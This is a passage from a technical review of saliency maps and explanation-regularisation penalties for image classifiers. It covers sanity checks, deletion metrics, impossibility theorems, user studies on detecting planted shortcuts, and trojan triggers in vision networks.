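In the second study, *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a small vision transformer for medical images. The network divides an image into 196 patches, scores each patch for each class, and averages these scores to get its prediction. The patch scores therefore provide a map without a separate saliency method. Angelakis compared this map with several others on 28 images, before and after randomising all the weights. One of the others, RISE, hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

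| Map | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM (adapted) | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The top patches of the built-in map suggest that it changed a lot, since the two versions share 10.9% of their top tenth and two unrelated rankings would share about 10%. Its cosine similarity suggests that it barely changed. Angelakis trusts the rankings, because smooth maps without negative scores have a high cosine similarity whatever they show. For example, the maps (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) have a correlation of 0, but their cosine similarity is 4/4.16 = 0.96, which mostly reflects their shared average of 1.

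The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Of the four methods in the table, integrated gradients responded most to the randomisation when measured by cosine similarity, but least when measured by the overlap of the top patches. The overlap figures therefore contradict Angelakis's description of it as the most clearly sensitive method under all the measures. With only 28 images, small differences between methods may not mean much.

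The right measure depends on how the saliency map will be used. If a doctor will look at the brightest few patches, the relevant measure is how much those patches overlap between maps. If a training penalty uses every signed score, a measure that ignores the sign will miss changes that affect the penalty.

### Testing the measures of faithfulness

Sanity checks do not measure faithfulness directly, so researchers usually add a deletion test, which erases pixels in the order of their saliency scores. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether such tests give consistent results. One common score is the average drop in the predicted probability f over L steps:

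[1/(L + 1)] · Σₖ (f(x) − f(x after k deletions))

If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6 and then 0.3, the score is (0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. A faithful map should give a high score when the most important pixels are removed first and a low score when the least important are removed first. A third measure, also called faithfulness, removes pixels one at a time and correlates each drop in probability with the pixel's saliency score.

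Tomsett and colleagues applied these measures to a CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy, using all 10,000 test images. They compared the input gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation), SHAP (which estimates a feature's average contribution across combinations of features) and an edge detector. They replaced each removed pixel with either the dataset's average colour or a random one.

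The ranking of the methods depended on which pixels were removed first and what replaced them. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best with the average colour as the replacement, and SHAP scored best with a random replacement. When the least important pixels were removed first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scoring best and gradient times input last. The edge detector does not use the network, yet it outscored real saliency methods on a test of faithfulness to that network.

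The measures also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over thousands of images is therefore a poor guide to which method to trust for a particular image.

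Part of the explanation is how the test removes information. Recolouring the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible, so a map that correctly highlights edges gets little credit. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and removing those areas first does little harm to the prediction. Altered images may also be unlike anything in the training data, which can itself lower the network's output. Another method, remove and retrain, addresses this by training a new network on the altered images, but it takes a lot of compute and evaluates a saliency method as a whole rather than individual maps.

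Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network and present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, but later work has found similar problems elsewhere. Zimmermann and Loho tested VGG16 on photographs with each map's highest-scoring 20% of pixels removed. A random map scored 1.585 (higher is better), compared with 1.245 for a variant of Grad-CAM, 1.217 for occlusion and 1.054 for a mask of the object's exact outline. One likely reason is that random deletion damages texture across the whole image, while deleting one solid region leaves the rest intact. In Angelakis's experiments, a random map scored slightly better than the built-in map, 0.376 to 0.364, on a test that restores the most important patches first, although the built-in map did better on most other tests.

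The outline's low score suggests that a deletion test may be misleading when used to evaluate explanation regularisation. Training a model to match annotation masks tends to produce maps with compact regions on the object. A deletion test may give such maps lower scores because of their shape, so a lower score after training would not by itself mean that the maps had become less faithful.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

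A failed sanity check rules out a saliency method for any task whose answer depends on the model. If the map of a bone X-ray is the same for a trained network and one with random weights, nobody can use it to find a fault in the trained network. The method may still be useful for tasks that depend only on the image, such as outlining objects. The failure applies only to the kind of image and network tested, as the experiments with pairs of photographs showed.

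Passing the test establishes much less, because a method can pass while highlighting the wrong pixels. Suppose a method computes the input gradient and then moves every score to a different pixel, using the same fixed shuffle each time. Shuffling two maps in the same way does not change their rank correlation, so this method does exactly as well on the rank-correlation test as the gradient does.

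The checks also compare networks that differ far more than the ones explanation regularisation has to distinguish. A trained network has almost nothing in common with a random one, but two digit classifiers may both have high training accuracy and share much of what they have learned, even if one relies on a grey square in the corner. A method can produce different maps for the first pair and similar maps for the second. Yona and Greenfeld's networks for digits and shapes are a closer comparison, since both had learned something useful and the maps showed which object each one needed. However, the digit and the shape were separate objects, while in the coloured digits that Rieger and colleagues used, colour and shape share the same pixels. Even a perfectly faithful map could therefore look the same for a network that uses the colour and one that uses the shape.

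## Can a model satisfy the penalty and still use the wrong feature?

A model can satisfy an explanation penalty exactly and still base its predictions on the feature that people marked as irrelevant, even when the saliency map is computed correctly. A gradient describes only very small changes to an input, so the gradient on that feature can be zero at every training example even though the model uses the feature.

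### A zero gradient is not zero reliance

Suppose a shortcut x takes only two values, such as 1 for a skin image with a coloured patch and 0 for one without. Let the model's logit be

z = 10(3x² − 2x³) − 5

The derivative is 60x(1 − x), which is 0 at both values.

| | x = 0 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Gradient of the logit | 0 | 15 | 0 |

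The penalty that Ross and colleagues use is proportional to the square of this gradient, so it is 0 for every image. Yet adding a patch moves the prediction from 0.007 to 0.993. The whole change happens at patch values between 0 and 1, where there are no images. Two ReLU units can do the same without a cubic, by producing a logit that is flat near 0, climbs steeply in the middle and is flat again near 1.

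Occlusion would reveal that the model relies on the patch. Changing x from 1 to 0 lowers the logit from 5 to −5, so the patch gets a score of 10. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also gives 10, the average of 60α(1 − α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The two methods must agree when there is only one feature, because integrated gradients scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

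A penalty could use the same idea by averaging the squared gradient at points along the line from 0 to 1. Here that average is 120. It can't be below 100 for any function that rises by 10 over that line, because the average gradient is 10 and the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. Such a penalty can reach zero only if the model stops using the patch.

When the penalty applies only at the training examples, it is often easier for a network to make its output flat around those examples than to stop using the shortcut, because it then needs no other evidence to keep its training accuracy. This evidently did not happen with the grey squares in the digit images. The network could have satisfied the penalty with a staircase-shaped response to shade, flat at each of the ten training shades, but it would then have failed on random shades, and its test accuracy was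 normal. A patch that is either present or absent would require only one step instead of a staircase.

Heo and colleagues produced a milder version in a network trained to classify points in a plane. They penalised the gradient on the vertical coordinate and plotted the boundary between the two classes. The boundary was nearly vertical at every training point, as the penalty required, but it curved overall, so the prediction still depended on the vertical coordinate. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

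They also prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, models whose functions can be made more or less smooth. Even if the shortcut's gradient is exactly zero at every training example, changing the shortcut by δ can still shift the output. Their lower bound on the shift grows with δ and becomes small only when the functions are very smooth. Smoothing a network that much may stop it from learning what it needs.

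The penalty can smooth the model, because shrinking all the gradients shrinks the marked ones too. In Heo and colleagues' harder digit task, half of each image was a coloured area that revealed the label. The penalty left a typical gradient of 0.0023 on the coloured half, which was still 26% of the gradient on the digit. Another network, trained to keep its predictions when the coloured half changed, had a gradient of 6.7 there. This was almost 3,000 times as large, but only 5% of that network's gradient on the digit. The two networks had similar accuracies on images with misleading colours, at 72.5% and 68.1%. The size of the penalty was therefore a poor guide to which network relied more on the colour.

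### Different gradients, same predictions

A classifier usually computes one logit fᵢ for each class i, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out what happens if one adds the same function g(x) to every logit. Each exponential gains a factor of exp(g), which cancels:

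exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) · exp(fᵢ) / [exp(g) · Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)] = pᵢ

The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, where g can be any function.

The earlier model has weights (2, 3), where x₂ is the shortcut. Written with two logits, it has 2x₁ + 3x₂ for "positive" and 0 for "negative", so the map for "positive" is (2, 3). Adding g = −3x₂ to both logits changes them to 2x₁ and −3x₂, and the map for "positive" becomes (2, 0). The map no longer shows the shortcut, but the model still gives "positive" a probability of 0.27 when the shortcut flips to −1.

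Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same term to every logit of a large image classifier. Grad-CAM maps computed from a logit then highlighted the same corner whether the picture showed a ball or a dog. The network's probabilities, and the maps computed from them, did not change. Ordinary training would not remove the added term, because the prediction error does not depend on it.

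A penalty on a single logit depends on g, so training can reduce the penalty by changing g alone. In the example, the prediction error depends only on the difference between the two logits' weights on x₂, which is 3. Training can move those weights from 3 and 0 to 0 and −3 without changing the error. This would not work if the penalty covered both logits, because two numbers that differ by 3 cannot both be close to 0.

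Several penalties escape the argument. The gradient of a log probability is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ

Adding the same function g to every logit changes the gradient of each log-probability by ∇g − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇g, which is 0 because the probabilities sum to 1. Adding g therefore can't change the penalty used by Ross and colleagues, or the version that Schramowski and colleagues apply to the last convolutional layer. It can't change the contrast version of GradMask either, because g cancels in the difference between two logits. It can change GradMask's simpler version, which penalises the gradient of the "unhealthy" output alone, and any other penalty on a map from one logit.

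Maps of probabilities have a drawback of their own. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives a formula for Grad-CAM before it discards negative values. If E_c is the map from the logit of class c, then, as *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows, the map from its probability is

p_c · Σₖ pₖ (E_c − Eₖ)

where the sum runs over the other classes. A shared g cancels in each difference. But the factors in front shrink the map of a confident prediction almost to nothing, as they did the derivative of p in the earlier worked example. Lerma and Lucas had already compared the options in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023). They generally favour probabilities, but suggest that logits may be better for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. They mention log probabilities as a third choice.

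Models with nearly the same outputs can differ even in the gradients of their log probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapidly oscillating term, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 while its gradient can change by 10. Unlike the argument about g, this one requires the network to fluctuate on a very fine scale, which weight decay discourages.

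### Why the maps look sensible anyway

If a logit's gradient can be almost anything, it is odd that ordinary networks so often produce maps that resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating the classifier as if it also contained a model of the images themselves. One can read the logits as defining a joint probability density over images and classes:

p(x, y = i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

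Z is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives the softmax probabilities. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of a logit is the gradient of log p(x | y = i), so the map shows which changes to the pixels would make the image more typical of class i. Adding g makes an image more or less typical of every class at once. This changes the maps but not the predictions, which depend only on the relative densities of the classes.

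They hypothesised that maps look sensible when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, along with three variants. The first had an extra loss term, called score matching, that brings the implicit density closer to the data, the second had a term that does the opposite, and the third had a penalty on the gradient at all pixels. They generated pictures from each network by repeatedly changing the pixels to raise one class's logit, and checked how often a separately trained classifier recognised that class.

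| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated pictures recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Density closer to the data | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Density further from the data | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on all gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The maps followed the same pattern. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks produced the maps that looked most like the objects, and the network with the worsened density produced the noisiest. The researchers also set the lowest-scoring pixels to the image's average colour and measured how well each network kept its accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks again did best.

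A network could do well on that test just by tolerating damaged images, so the researchers repeated it with the ordinary network making all the predictions. The maps of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own map at identifying pixels that the ordinary network didn't need. This is good evidence that the maps carry information about the images. It is also a problem for anyone who wants a map to describe one particular model, since other networks' maps were more accurate than the model's own.

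The experiment doesn't establish that the density is the cause. The network with the gradient penalty had no term for the density and still produced the most recognisable pictures, which the researchers could not explain. They also don't explain why ordinary training should bring the density close to the data. Srinivas and Bordt (2023) later argued in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that gradients look sensible to people when unrealistic changes to an image affect a model's output less than realistic ones do.

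Under either explanation, a saliency map that outlines a dog may reflect what pictures of dogs look like rather than what the network uses to tell a dog from a wolf. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of single logits to interpret classifiers.

### Directions the training data leave open

A prediction error can only constrain a model where there are data. Suppose two features are equal in every training example, so that x₂ = x₁. A linear model then computes

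w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁

and the data determine only the sum of the weights. The weights (2, 3), (5, 0), (0, 5) and (10, −5) all give the same predictions on the training data and on any test data in which the features stay equal. Their gradient maps are completely different.

Realistic images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so a network has a lot of freedom to change its gradients without changing its outputs on those images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input, then for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on all the data and a gradient map close to almost any chosen target. The theorem does not show that training with an ordinary annotation mask will find such a classifier.

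This freedom allows explanation regularisation to work. In the earlier worked example, a penalty on x₂ favours (5, 0) over other weights that fit the training data equally well.

The same freedom lets a saliency map improve while the model behaves as before. Suppose x₂ is a coloured patch and x₃ is a faint edge of the patch just outside the mask, so x₃ always equals x₂. In training, the proper evidence, x₁, also equals both. The penalty applies only to x₂.

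| Weights on (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Gradient on the marked feature | Probability at (1, 1, 1) | Probability at (1, −1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 3, 0) | 3 | 0.993 | 0.27 |
| (2, 0, 3) | 0 | 0.993 | 0.27 |
| (5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

Moving the weight from the patch to its edge removes the patch from the map but doesn't change the prediction on any realistic image, because the edge changes whenever the patch does. The predictions would differ only on an image in which someone had altered the patch but not its edge. The penalty is the same for this model and the one with weights (5, 0, 0), and weight decay again favours the one that relies on the shortcut.

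The outcome depends on whether the mask covers every copy of the shortcut and whether the shortcut and the proper evidence still occur together when the model is used. Copies can be less obvious than an edge. For example, images with a patch may tend to come from a certain camera, which gives the whole image a certain tint. There is some evidence that maps improve more than behaviour in practice. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, losses that constrain the map raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average and accuracy by at most 1.6.

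### Gradients on regions the model does not need

The opposite mismatch also occurs, with large gradients in a region that has no bearing on the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built the BlockMNIST dataset to show this. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label.

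Networks trained on these images had a test accuracy of 99.99%. Setting every pixel of the pattern to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks did not need the pattern. Yet their gradients highlighted the block with the pattern as well as the block with the digit.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. In a second version of the dataset, where the digit was always at the top, gradients highlighted the digit but not the pattern, as the hypothesis predicts.

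Leakage can arise even in a simple model. Suppose the evidence is a 1 or a −1 that can appear in any of five positions, with 0 in the others, and the model adds up all five. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). This correctly measures the output's sensitivity to each position, but only the second position contributed to the output. Gradient times input gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which marks only that position.

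A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so the gradient cannot reveal which position holds the evidence in a particular input. Shah and colleagues prove that more flexible networks can have the same problem. They consider an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, and data in which some positions can hold the evidence and others only ever hold noise. If training converges, it reaches a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. At least one such classifier has equally large gradients at every position that can hold the evidence, and zero gradient at the noise-only positions.

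On real images, where nobody knows which pixels a network uses, they used a version of remove and retrain. They ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate. This was true for a simple network on photographs of house numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient ranking was mostly no better than a random one. For larger networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels were more useful whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels remained.

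This last result is weaker evidence about the original network than the BlockMNIST result, because it measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

Shah and colleagues found cases where gradients did not mislead. Adversarially trained networks passed their test on all four real datasets, and on BlockMNIST, where these networks were 99.99% accurate, their gradients highlighted only the digit. A penalty on gradients in the block with the pattern could therefore, in principle, reach zero without making the classifier worse. But for an ordinary network, the penalty would start by correcting a reliance on that block that did not exist.

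### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients detected the shortcut with two values, but that does not necessarily make it a safer choice for the penalty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They call a method complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline inputs. They call it linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

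The theorem concerns what happens when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. Choose any two possible behaviours in that range, for instance that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. Someone who sees only the feature's score has to decide which one the model has. For any rule they might use,

true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1

which is no better than a coin toss. Each rate is the worst case over all the models with that behaviour.

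The first main assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline outside the range in question. The second is that the class of models includes ones that combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this assumption.

The proof works by adjusting the model outside the range until the score takes whatever value one likes. With a single feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, every complete method gives the score f(1) − f(0). These functions show how little that determines:

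| Function | Score at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | None |
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | Output falls |
| max(−x, x − 1) | 0 | Output rises |

The last function would satisfy a penalty on integrated gradients at both x = 0 and x = 1, although its output varies with x everywhere except at a single turning point. So a penalty on integrated gradients can also miss a model's use of a feature, but at different inputs than a penalty on the gradient.

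A worst case over all possible models may be too pessimistic about the models that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. The tasks included using a feature's score to tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. However, the image experiments varied one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, a much smaller change than adding or removing a patch.

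The theorem leaves several things standing:

- For a linear model, most saliency methods recover the behaviour correctly.
- For small enough changes, the gradient always distinguishes a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does.
- The score still answers the question it was built for. With one feature, it is exactly the change in output between the baseline and the input, which is what matters for a patch that is present or absent. With several features that interact this is less simple. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each feature ½, although removing either one lowers the output by 1.
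- One can change the feature and run the model again.

Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this last option for models whose output cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and one wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect this for a single feature about 92% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. Testing a known shortcut takes far fewer trials because one knows which change to make. For example, pasting a patch into an image takes one extra run of the model.

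### Correlated features in retrained models

A more recent theorem, from Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) in *The Attribution Impossibility*, concerns rankings of features across many models by overall importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values across a dataset. The paper asks for a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. A stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to the sense of "complete" in which scores add up.

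No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the importance of two correlated features. Suppose one model gives more importance to feature j, and another gives more to feature k. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, but a faithful ranking of the second model must put k first. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof by computer. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed between retrained models.

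The theorem allows a faithful map of any one model, so it is not a criticism of saliency maps. In the example with two equal features, a model with weights (5, 0) and a model with weights (0, 5) fit the data equally well, and their maps differ but are both correct. The theorem also allows a stable ranking if ties are permitted, which Caraker and colleagues obtain by averaging the scores of many models. When they averaged at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of the comparisons flipped. The average describes what models of this kind tend to use, so it cannot show whether the model someone plans to deploy relies on a shortcut.

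The theorem's main condition may also fail under explanation regularisation. Caraker and colleagues list training methods with a built-in preference between features as an exception, and an annotation mask provides such a preference. If the mask marks x₂ as irrelevant and the penalty is effective, every retrained model should put most of its weight on x₁, and the rankings should agree. The rankings would also agree if the mask had marked the wrong feature.

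## Can people find a model's errors from saliency maps?

In interactive versions of explanation regularisation, a person looks at a model's saliency maps and marks what is wrong. Other people use the maps without retraining the model, to decide whether it is fit for use. Both uses depend on the maps helping people find the model's errors. Nobody has a list of an ordinary model's errors to check against, so researchers plant an error and test whether the maps show it, or whether people looking at the maps find it.

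### Four kinds of planted error

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tests model explanations on four faults: a shortcut in the training data, wrong training labels, accidentally reset weights, and test images unlike the training data.

In one experiment, saliency maps revealed that a classifier used the background as a shortcut. Researchers trained it on photographs in which they had pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown only sky or bamboo, with no animal, the classifier predicted the animal paired with that background 97% of the time. The researchers compared maps from 15 saliency methods with a mask that gave all the importance to the background. The similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods, and almost exactly 0 for random maps.

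A second mask weighted the background by each method's own map of the empty scene, so the test partly compared a method with itself. With this mask, the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, scored highest, although it had scored only 0.075 against the first mask.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) also dispute the first mask. They found that a model trained on the same pictures can be highly accurate on the backgrounds alone and on the animals alone, so a map that highlights the bird may be correct.

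The maps did not reveal wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. One reason may be that a map shows where the evidence is, but not which label the model inferred from it. If a network has learned to label a particular bird as a dog, its map may still highlight the bird. It is also unclear how many of the wrong labels the network had learned. The reported training accuracy was 93.2%, and a network that had learned none of the wrong labels would still match about 90% of the labels.

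When the weights were reset, the maps from guided backpropagation and related methods barely changed, as in the earlier sanity checks. Maps of unfamiliar images could also mislead people. For a picture of clothing, the gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70 but a rank correlation of 0.001. The two maps look alike to a person, although their pixel rankings are unrelated.

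### Asking people to approve a model

The same researchers asked 54 people, recruited through a university mailing list, to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. More than 80% said they had experience with machine learning. They saw photographs, the model's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready for sale. One of the faulty models had learned from pictures in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles. The longer version of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* gives the average ratings:

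| Map shown | Sound model | Model trained with the background shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one, while people who saw integrated gradients maps rated it slightly higher. The paper's summary, that people failed to identify defective models from the maps, is therefore too harsh for two of the three methods. Most participants also said that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they had expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the faulty model.

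The study had no group without maps, so some participants may have become suspicious just from seeing every beagle in a canyon. Participants firmly rejected models with other faults, such as randomised labels or a reset top layer, but because the predictions were wrong. They could recognise the mistakes because they knew what the breeds looked like. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people without this knowledge might behave differently.

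### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether saliency maps help people who don't already have a particular shortcut in mind. The researchers used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

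They confirmed each network's reliance without using maps, by adding the shortcut to images that lacked it and counting how often the prediction switched to the linked class. A network counted as faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for all three shortcuts. They then computed maps for images containing the tag and compared them with a mask of the tag alone:

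| Saliency method | Bone age: network uses the tag | Bone age: network ignores it | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: network ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps matched the tag nearly as well when the network did not use it as when it did. For the dogs, the gradient map matched slightly better when the network did not use the tag. Part of every score may come from the large empty area that the map and mask share, but a highlighted tag in one of these maps still gives little reason to conclude that the network depends on it. The networks did rely on the blurred background, yet their maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 against the mask.

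A user who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only images without one. For those images, the researchers compared the maps of faulty and sound networks and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their numbers don't clearly support this. The similarity for gradient maps on the bone-age task was 0.37, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has only one network, so they can't compare maps, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues against the broad conclusion because some kinds of explanation may be effective for unknown shortcuts. It also judges explanations by comparing models with and without the shortcut.

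A second user study, with 200 people, included a group who saw only predictions. Half the participants got a warning about possible shortcuts. The predictions-only group gave the faulty dog classifier a median rating of 4 out of 5, with or without the warning. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, also with or without the warning, and gave the sound classifier a median of 4. The maps made people more hesitant about the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Because the user chooses the concept, TCAV can reveal reliance on a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for it.

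Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend saliency maps only for confirming a visible shortcut that one already suspects. The check uses images that contain the shortcut and the map for the class it is linked to. They also mention a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which saliency maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did.

### Data that leave only one feature to use

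Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which they could be sure what the model used. They took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. They then altered the images in one class by blurring, brightening, shifting the hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network that is nearly always right on such data must be using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers examined the saliency maps of those 70.

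The score is the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the altered region:

Σ |sᵢ| inside the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

where sᵢ is the saliency score of pixel i. It should be close to 100%. A random map scores whatever share of the image the region covers. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image on average, which is about half of the way from chance to perfect. None of the five methods was consistently close to 100%.

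A network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence, so a correct map for an image in the unaltered class should highlight the place where the watermark would have been. The methods generally detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, so a map may mislead people most about negative predictions, such as "no cancer". SHAP also gave larger watermarks more importance. This is a drawback in a diagnostic tool, because people need the most help with faults they would not notice themselves.

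The researchers ran a similar test on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, and the trained network was more than 97% accurate. They used its attention weights as saliency scores. Articles received 8.6% of the weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words, and averaged 10.3% of the weight over eleven training runs. The network combines each word with its neighbours before it applies the weights, so a high weight on "beer" may reflect information about the "the" in front of it, but a reader of the map would still pick out the wrong word.

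Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test a saliency method before using it on a real model, by training another model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method finds that feature.

### Hidden triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted a rarer kind of fault called a trojan, a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. For each trigger, they added small pictures to about one in 3,000 training images and changed the labels. A smiley face anywhere in a photograph then made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test set would give little sign of the trojans.

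Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on the easiest version of the task, in which the images already contained a trigger. They measured the correlation between each map and a mask of the trigger over 100 images, for two networks, and used an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods, including the input gradient and LIME, did somewhat better than the edge detector on average. The task suits occlusion because covering a compact patch removes the whole trigger at once. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion can struggle with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together.

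An earlier analysis by the same group used the average absolute difference between map and mask instead of the correlation. By this measure, most methods did better than the edge detector, but only occlusion consistently did better than a blank map of zeros. A 64 × 64 pixel patch covers 8.2% of a 224 × 224 image, so a blank map has an average error of only 0.082. A map with a score of 1 on the whole patch and 0.1 everywhere else has a higher error, 0.092, although it correlates perfectly with the mask and anyone looking at it would spot the trigger. Doing worse than a blank map on this measure is therefore weaker evidence against a method than doing worse than an edge detector on correlation.

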